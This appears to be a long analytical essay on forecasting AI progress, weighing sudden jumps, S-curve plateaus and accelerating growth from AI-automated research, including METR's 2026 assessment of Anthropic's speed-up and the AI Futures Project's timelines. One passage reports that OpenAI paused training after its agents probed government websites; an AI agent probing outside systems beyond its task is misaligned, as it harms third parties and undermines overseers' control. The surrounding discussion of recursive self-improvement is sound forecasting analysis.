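AI Impacts' survey partly supports this reply. Trends in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each. Trends closer to a product's main purpose averaged 0.3, though the survey had only six of these. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for Yudkowsky's view, since they combined newly discovered physics with a critical threshold. They also followed a sudden increase in spending through the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Leading AI companies' spending is already growing severalfold a year, so a sudden increase in spending is less likely to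 produce a similar surprise.

Yudkowsky can fairly reply that a technology may improve smoothly and still cross a threshold that the technical record doesn't show. Early cars improved for years while horses still did most of the work, and no one could have predicted from that improvement alone when cars would replace horses.

In an exchange that began in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction to disagree about. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given it at least twice the probability, though both had thought it unlikely. But an early milestone is equally consistent with a jump and with a smooth trend that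 is steeper than expected, and the public ECI showed no visible break that summer.

Christiano's definition provides a more direct test, but it can't be applied soon. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and it has recently grown by around 3%.

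## Levelling off: the S-curve framework

Even people who trust METR's exponential trend expect it to level off eventually, because nothing can keep doubling forever. Supporters of the S-curve framework think this will happen soon enough to affect forecasts. Some look for signs of it by fitting a curve with a ceiling to the data. Others argue from causes, such as a coming shortage of money or electricity, and their case has held up better.

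### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

The logistic curve follows from a simple rule. If y is the quantity, K its ceiling and r its early growth rate, then

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

so the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. In an epidemic, y is the number of people who have caught the disease. Each case causes new ones, but as the epidemic spreads, more and more of an infected person's contacts have already had it.

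The table shows the rule at work on a quantity that starts out doubling every 120 days, close to recent estimates for time horizons.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 days | in 795 days |
| 10% | 133 days | in 380 days |
| 25% | 160 days | in 190 days |
| 50% | 240 days | now |
| 75% | 480 days | 190 days ago |

At one tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only from 120 days to about 133. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which is far too wide to reveal such a change. The inflection point is then only about a year away. Extending the original exponential from the one-tenth point would give a forecast less than twice the actual value at the inflection point, but more than eight times the actual value a year later.

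*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the damping term, the part of the rule in brackets. With logistic damping, early data are informative about r but hardly about K, and after the inflection point the reverse is true. With other kinds of damping, early data contain no information about the ceiling. In one example, the growth rate stays constant until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls. Even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not reveal K. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but with what the researchers call "spurious certainty".

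Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too soon. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. One peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high.

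### The Wharton curves

Ge and colleagues, who work at the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School, published their analysis in February 2026. It covers 15 AI models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their single logistic curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, but METR's own paper had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

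The Wharton team also built a second model to explain why progress might look exponential before a plateau. It treats the time horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here, *base* is what a model can do without reasoning, and *reasoning* is the improvement from training it to reason. *Reasoning* is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the two constants set their weights. The team multiplied *base* and *reasoning* because reasoning depends on a strong base model and increases what that model can do.

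The base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning models came out. The reasoning curve was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. In December 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer, described such a shift from scaling to reasoning. Under the new dominant narrative, model scaling was dead and hopes had moved to "inference scaling", which means giving a model more computing power while it answers.

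The paper also contains a theorem about stacked S-curves. It concerns the product of k logistic curves that are equally steep and have inflection points evenly spaced, α units of time apart. The product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing while the curves level off one after another, and reaches a plateau after the last inflection point. In the middle phase, its value at time x is roughly

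exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

which corresponds to a growth rate of k − x/α. With three curves, the growth rate starts at 3 and falls steadily to zero.

The theorem supports the claim that growth ends when breakthroughs stop coming. But on a log scale, the curve it describes bends downward throughout the middle phase, while METR's line has, if anything, bent upward since reasoning models arrived. The fitted model can reproduce an upward bend because its reasoning part starts from zero and adds to growth when it appears, whereas the theorem's curves all grow from the beginning.

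To compare the curves, the team calculated how far each was from the data used to fit it. The last column below gives the square root of the error, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 min |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 min |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 min |

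The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. They did not test any curve on held-out data, and their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line. They call the comparison unfair because they fitted the curves by different methods. They have not verified that base and reasoning capabilities multiply, and they left out other sources of progress. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Even so, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, replaced the question in the original title with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

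### How squared minutes favour the newest models

METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The single S-curve minimises squared error in minutes, which gives the models very different weights:

| Model | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 |
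| o3 | 110 minutes | 121 minutes | 121 |

In these invented fits, a 10% error on o3 counts more than a thousand times as much as a tenfold error on GPT-2. The few newest models therefore largely determine the shape of the curve.

This also makes the exponential's poor score misleading. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 models is a total squared error of about 5,100, and a single 71-minute miss could account for nearly all of it. Since o3 was above METR's long-run line, at least some of the error came from models that did better than the exponential predicted. A curve that is steep in 2025 can fit the data better than METR's line just because it is steep there, whether or not progress has begun to flatten.

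### What later models did to the plateau

There was already evidence against the single S-curve before the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper did not include, came out in November 2025 with a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Nine months earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had set the record at 59 minutes. A logistic curve centred on 6 June 2025 can rise that much in those nine months only if its early doubling time was about six weeks, a third of METR's figure for the period since 2023. However, the estimate for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, and the curve could still fit if the true horizon were half as long.

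Later models make that argument much harder to sustain. A curve that passes near GPT-5 levels off at six hours, and only the lowest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls below that limit.

Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour estimate is at the edge of what METR can measure, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon. Mythos therefore completed about four in five tasks of a length at which GPT-5 completed half. For its 50% horizon to be below six hours, its success rate would have to fall much more steeply with task length than METR has found for other recent models. The early plateau is no longer credible, and some forum sceptics have conceded this. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post that attacked people for extrapolating METR's trend, was updated in 2026 with a note that begins "It looks like I was wrong!"

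The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, but its ceiling can be roughly estimated. METR's long-run line, starting from o3's revised horizon of two hours, reaches about eight hours in June 2026. After its inflection point, the reasoning part can at most double the horizon, so the model levels off at around 16 hours, or slightly more if base models are still improving. Mythos Preview had already reached that level in April. Faisal's second-hand figure of a working week would put recent models well above the ceiling, though on a different set of tasks.

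Adding a third S-curve would correct the fit. But if another curve can be added whenever progress passes a predicted ceiling, the approach can account for past progress but is not much use for forecasting.

### Alexander's reply and the age rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that all exponentials end but complains that forecasters tend to place the end at the moment they make their forecast. Official forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly and wrongly predicted that growth in solar power would level off. (He credits them to a "World Energy Organization", but the International Energy Agency publishes the *Outlook*.) The United Nations kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, but they mostly kept falling, though South Korea's may have stopped last year. His top example is the Wharton curve, which the next model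 overshot.

Alexander chose cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off sooner than it did, so his examples show that this mistake happens but not how often. He also describes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h.

For trends whose causes are unknown, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, under which the median remaining life of a trend equals its present age. The reasoning is that a trend observed at a random moment is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. More generally, a trend that has lasted T years has an x/(T + x) chance of ending within the next x years. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years.

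Predictions of peak oil are a small test of the rule. Sandberg and colleagues recount that in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. The modern oil industry was then 97 years old, so the rule gives a 31% chance of a global peak by 2000. World production kept growing well past 2000, so the rule's forecast was better than Hubbert's. But the rule gives only a 13% chance of an American peak by 1970, and American production peaked that year, although shale oil took it higher decades later. Hubbert had based his predictions on how much oil was in the ground. Two cases cannot validate a rule about probabilities, but the American one illustrates Alexander's own advice to use knowledge of the causes where it exists.

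Applying the rule to AI raises another difficulty, because the answer depends on when the trend started:

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Large-scale language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's analysis puts that in 2024, which makes the chance of another change within two years closer to 50% than to 22%. That change could be in either direction, and the last one was an acceleration. The rule is a good reason not to be sure that the bend is imminent, but it offers little assurance that the present pace will last two more years.

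### Limits on money, power, chips and data

A forecaster can predict from causes that AI progress will level off, even if it hasn't slowed yet. The argument is that progress depends on inputs whose rapid growth can't continue much beyond 2030.

Money is the simplest limit to calculate. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from almost $40 billion, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, it would reach about $640 billion a year in late 2028, $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, or about a third of current American economic output. For comparison, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Revenue is not yet holding AI companies back, since Todd found that it was growing even faster than fourfold a year. But no company can keep growing at such rates once it accounts for a large part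 of the economy.

Electricity would become a constraint at around the same time. In September 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If each year the compute at the largest site quadruples and chips do a third more work per unit of energy, power use there would triple annually, reaching 77 gigawatts by September 2030, roughly a sixth of average American electricity consumption. Spreading the work over several sites would ease the strain on local grids but not reduce the total.

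Chip supply is also limited, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. TSMC can make more AI chips for a while by using capacity that now goes to phone chips, but once it has switched that capacity over, it will need more factories to increase output further.

The limit on data is the least certain. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways past shortages of training data, but he does not claim to know how long this can continue. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training material, because a program can check the answers. That is much harder for work that depends on judgment, where METR's November update found models weaker. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress on such work while software time horizons keep rising.

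These limits are evidence for a slowdown, but not necessarily for an S-curve. Suppose spending stopped growing and a dollar bought 40% more computing power each year. Compute would then grow 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. If time horizons kept their present relationship to compute, their doubling time would lengthen from four months to about 16. A tenfold gain would take about four and a half years instead of 13 months, but there would be no ceiling. On a log scale, the trend line would become less steep, much as Nesov expects after 2029–2032. The limits are therefore a good reason to distrust a ten-year extrapolation, but only weak evidence for a slowdown in 2027.

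### Waiting for a breakthrough

Progress could also slow if current methods stop producing gains before researchers find new ones. The two-part Wharton model assumes this, since it includes nothing to replace reasoning after gains from reasoning level off.

Alexander answers this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* by applying the age rule to breakthroughs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. It gives the same chance of an advance as large as deep learning itself within about five years. He adds that companies have many untried ideas but little reason to risk money on them while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he would expect a few months of confusion before one of these ideas succeeded and progress resumed at its old rate.

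The first part of this answer is stronger than the second. A 25% chance is too high to rule out a breakthrough, though it leaves a 75% chance that no advance on the scale of the transformer arrives within three years. The second part, that some shelved idea will work when companies need it, is a guess. Still, the lack of a breakthrough slows progress only if existing methods stop producing gains, and the steady rise of the public ECI since September 2024 shows no sign of that yet.

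### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow progress on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September after its agents probed government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

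METR's exponential chart may have made a slowdown more likely. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped build support for a slowdown even before the subject reached American front pages in summer 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

A short pause delays the trend without changing its slope. If time horizons double every 120 days, a company that stops for two weeks will have a horizon about 8% shorter than it otherwise would, and it will stay two weeks behind. Pausing for two weeks in every ten would change the slope, lengthening the doubling time from 120 days to 150. A single six-month pause would leave the company's horizon at about a third of what it would have been, but the longest horizon in the field would fall that far behind only if the company's competitors paused too.

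## Accelerating growth: when AI speeds up AI research

Money, chips and electricity limit how much AI can be improved by spending more every year. But progress could speed up even without faster-growing budgets if AI systems did more of the research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems sooner. This feedback loop is the main reason to expect accelerating growth, in which doubling times keep getting shorter.

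The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research was mostly a theory until November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic that found fairly good evidence that the company's progress had sped up. The evidence about the cause is mostly secret, and progress may not keep accelerating.

### When the loop sustains itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines what would happen if AI could do every job in AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. All further progress would come from software, which here includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Forethought expects that automated researchers would soon far outnumber today's leading human researchers, so progress would suddenly speed up. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on two opposing effects.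 Better software makes the automated researchers more productive, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose that automated researchers work faster in proportion to the software's capability. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative research makes software 2.8 times as capable. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but the researchers now work 2.8 times as fast, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.7, software becomes only 1.6 times as capable, and the next doubling takes 23% longer. The loop therefore sustains accelerating growth only when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

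Forethought estimated r by comparing past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. For language models, one analysis found that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, and another found that the cost of running a model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. At that rate, r is above 1 if research effort took longer than six months to double, and Forethought concluded that it probably did.

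This estimate is weak because researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers doubles, compute for experiments quadruples and software capability quadruples. Crediting the researchers with all of the progress gives an r of 2. If labour and compute instead matter equally, doubling only one of them raises research input by half a doubling. Research input then grew by one and a half doublings, and each doubling of input produced 1.33 doublings of software capability. If compute stops growing, doubling the researchers adds half a doubling of input and only 0.67 doublings of software capability, so progress slows down. The same history could therefore support a forecast of accelerating or slowing progress, depending on how much of the credit belongs to compute.

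Forethought sees two main obstacles, the fixed supply of compute and the months it can take to train a new generation of models. It argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so researchers could keep getting more out of the same chips. That is plausible, but past data are a poor guide to how far these gains would go, because labour and compute were growing together. The supply of chips also probably wouldn't stay fixed, which makes a self-sustaining loop more likely than in Forethought's scenario.

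The question was still open in July 2026, when METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham. The note introduces a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether this feedback could sustain itself.

### Why accelerating curves give finite dates

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the one before. The first n doublings take

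D(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is below 1, the doubling times add up to D/(1 − q), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A forecaster who assumes this pattern therefore gets a date rather than just a growth rate.

In the simple version of Forethought's loop, q is 2^(1/r − 1), so the strength of the loop determines the date. The table assumes a first doubling of six months.

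| q | Matching r | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 5 years | never |
| 0.95 | 1.08 | 17 months | 4 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 16 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.47 | 15 months | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 13 months | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the time to infinity but shortens the first three doublings by less than a month. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to detect that difference, so in practice q comes from theory or judgment. The time to ten doublings is a more sensible target than the time to infinity, but estimates of it still range from about a year and a half to five years.

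In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* for building superexponential curves into its projections of time horizons. With such curves, the measured starting point hardly affects the result, even though it is the part of the forecast that rests most directly on data. Suppose an analyst wants to know when the time horizon will reach a working year of 2,000 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. With an ordinary exponential, starting from 4 minutes instead of 4 hours delays the date by about two years. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (q = 0.9), the delay is about seven months, and if q is 0.8, it is only about two months.

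A common defence of such curves is that an AI able to do any job a person can do would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some finite level of ability. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't justify any particular value of q.

The forecasters conceded part of the criticism in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this disagreement can produce vastly different predictions. They also found it unclear what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster software engineers are with AI, subtract one and extrapolate the doubling time of the remainder. If engineers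 are three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2, and after one doubling they are five times as fast. This method doesn't assume an infinite value at a fixed date, but it depends on knowing how much faster AI actually makes engineers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up AI had caused. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI agents. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

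METR's main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal benchmark index. The table combines findings that Zvi quotes with two from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about METR's assessment.

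| Estimate | Current pace relative to earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate falls as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. METR also suggests two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

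METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a normal rate for that period would have been 20% higher, the speed-up on the AECI would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But METR could also be underestimating the change, because automating more of the research could speed it up further.

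METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part when the pace first rose in late 2025. It has ruled out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, but not others, such as an unusually good series of ideas or a shift of effort towards work that raises benchmark scores.

Little of the positive evidence that AI is the cause is public. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier METR survey, published in May, the median respondent reported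 that AI tripled their speed (METR, 2026). METR expected such figures to overstate the change in the value of respondents' work, for which median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying that explaining the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the attribution of the speed-up to AI. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers at the two organisations were uncertain about how to combine it.

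Critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR takes no money from AI companies, but that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR says such an offer would now require the researcher to withdraw. However, Zvi reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who also forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

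Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The agreement makes a serious error in METR's handling of the data less likely, but both organisations relied on Anthropic's records.

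The difference between just under two and just over two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration.

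When the assessment came out, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including its position on the policy's thresholds (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The most useful addition would be evidence that AI is causing the acceleration, since the benchmark trend is already partly public.

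Growth accelerates only if its rate keeps rising. If Anthropic's index continues to rise at its new, doubled rate, the change was a single change in slope, like the one that followed the first reasoning models. Accelerating growth remains possible, since METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

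### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and calls the result very uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her first assumption is that AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Their growth rates therefore add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the extra progress. Let s be software's share of the earlier progress and p the new overall pace relative to the old one. Software then has to improve faster by a factor of

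x = 1 + (p − 1)/s

When the pace doubles, x is 3 if software previously provided half of the progress and 2.5 if it provided two-thirds. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important for finding better software. In the standard economic formula for this, Cobb–Douglas, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute has not sped up, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

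The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes an ever larger uplift while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. Anthropic has been moving faster for months, so Cotra raises her estimate of the uplift to perhaps 10. A tenfold uplift is as if each researcher could do everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

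The steps are sound, but they magnify errors in the starting figure. The next table repeats all but the last step for several values of the overall pace, assuming that software provided half of the earlier progress and that labour and compute are equally important.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

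METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore implies a tenfold range for the uplift. The uplift also depends on labour's share of research output. For a doubled pace, it is 27 if that share is one-third, 9 if it is half, and about 5 if it is two-thirds.

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift in the staff polls. This offers some reassurance that a doubled pace is compatible with dramatic self-reports. But METR considers the polls very weak, and reasonable assumptions can produce almost any uplift from threefold to 25-fold.

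Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). He added that others at METR disagreed. A reader of the note objected that making code easier to produce may just let a team test more product ideas, without finding good ones any more often. Even on Kwa's assumptions, the calculation supports an uplift above 2, which is compatible with an uplift of 10 but is little evidence for it.

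Cotra concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her conclusion is reasonable if the doubling is real, but the policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier period. Her case is weaker if 2023–2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible.

She then argues that the acceleration could compound, in which case the naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. On her assumptions, raising the pace from twice to four times its old rate would require software to improve about seven times as fast as it used to. Labour uplift would have to rise roughly fivefold, from 9 to 49, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If uplift doubles every four months or so, as the staff polls might suggest, that increase would take about nine months. It could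 take far longer if the polls mainly reflect enthusiasm for a new model.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, responded to METR's assessment within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November, estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is about the figure you get if AI caused 80% of the increase that METR measured on the AECI. The estimate puts the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

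All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their timelines have shortened a lot since August, when Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030.

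They reached the new dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
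| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if a software loop sustains itself | 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out the feedback loop. The first assumes that the recent pace continues, so a reader can doubt accelerating growth and still take the forecast seriously. But that reader must accept the group's estimate of how good a model's research judgment has to be, which is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. The six methods are also not independent evidence, because most of them depend on the same few sources from inside Anthropic, including staff polls that METR itself hardly trusts.

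The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method and deserves the most caution. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November below 4%, and the others' versions had put it even lower. To get the February median, the group discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate, so the forecast relies on a small set of runs that were unlikely under the model. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. The forecasters considered several explanations for why their model had been so wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

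When an observation is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24, within the range Greenblatt had expected. A forecaster who found METR's estimate surprising should probably settle on a speed-up between 1.24 and 1.7. Zvi, who was less surprised by the estimate, also thinks it may be too high. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

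The group has changed its dates before. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He did so partly because time horizons were growing faster. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

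In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They reached this figure by combining the predictions by category. Treating the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that method a worse guide. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. By July, preliminary data had raised their main estimate to about 75%.

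Progress could thus be at three-quarters of the predicted pace in July and five months ahead of schedule in November. The grades combine many measures, whereas the five-month lead concerns only how much AI is speeding up research. This speedup matters more for a forecast of accelerating growth, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The grades suggest that the group's scenario was somewhat too fast on most things outsiders could check.

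### Is the loop strong enough?

OpenAI's experience is the clearest reason for doubt. In November, it published its own study of AI-assisted research, with richer data than METR could release about Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, the study found only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's models on a measure similar to the AECI. Yet many OpenAI employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day and found them valuable. Heavy use of AI in research evidently does not guarantee a doubled pace. The public ECI frontier, which includes both companies' released models, had also continued to advance at its steady rate through the summer.

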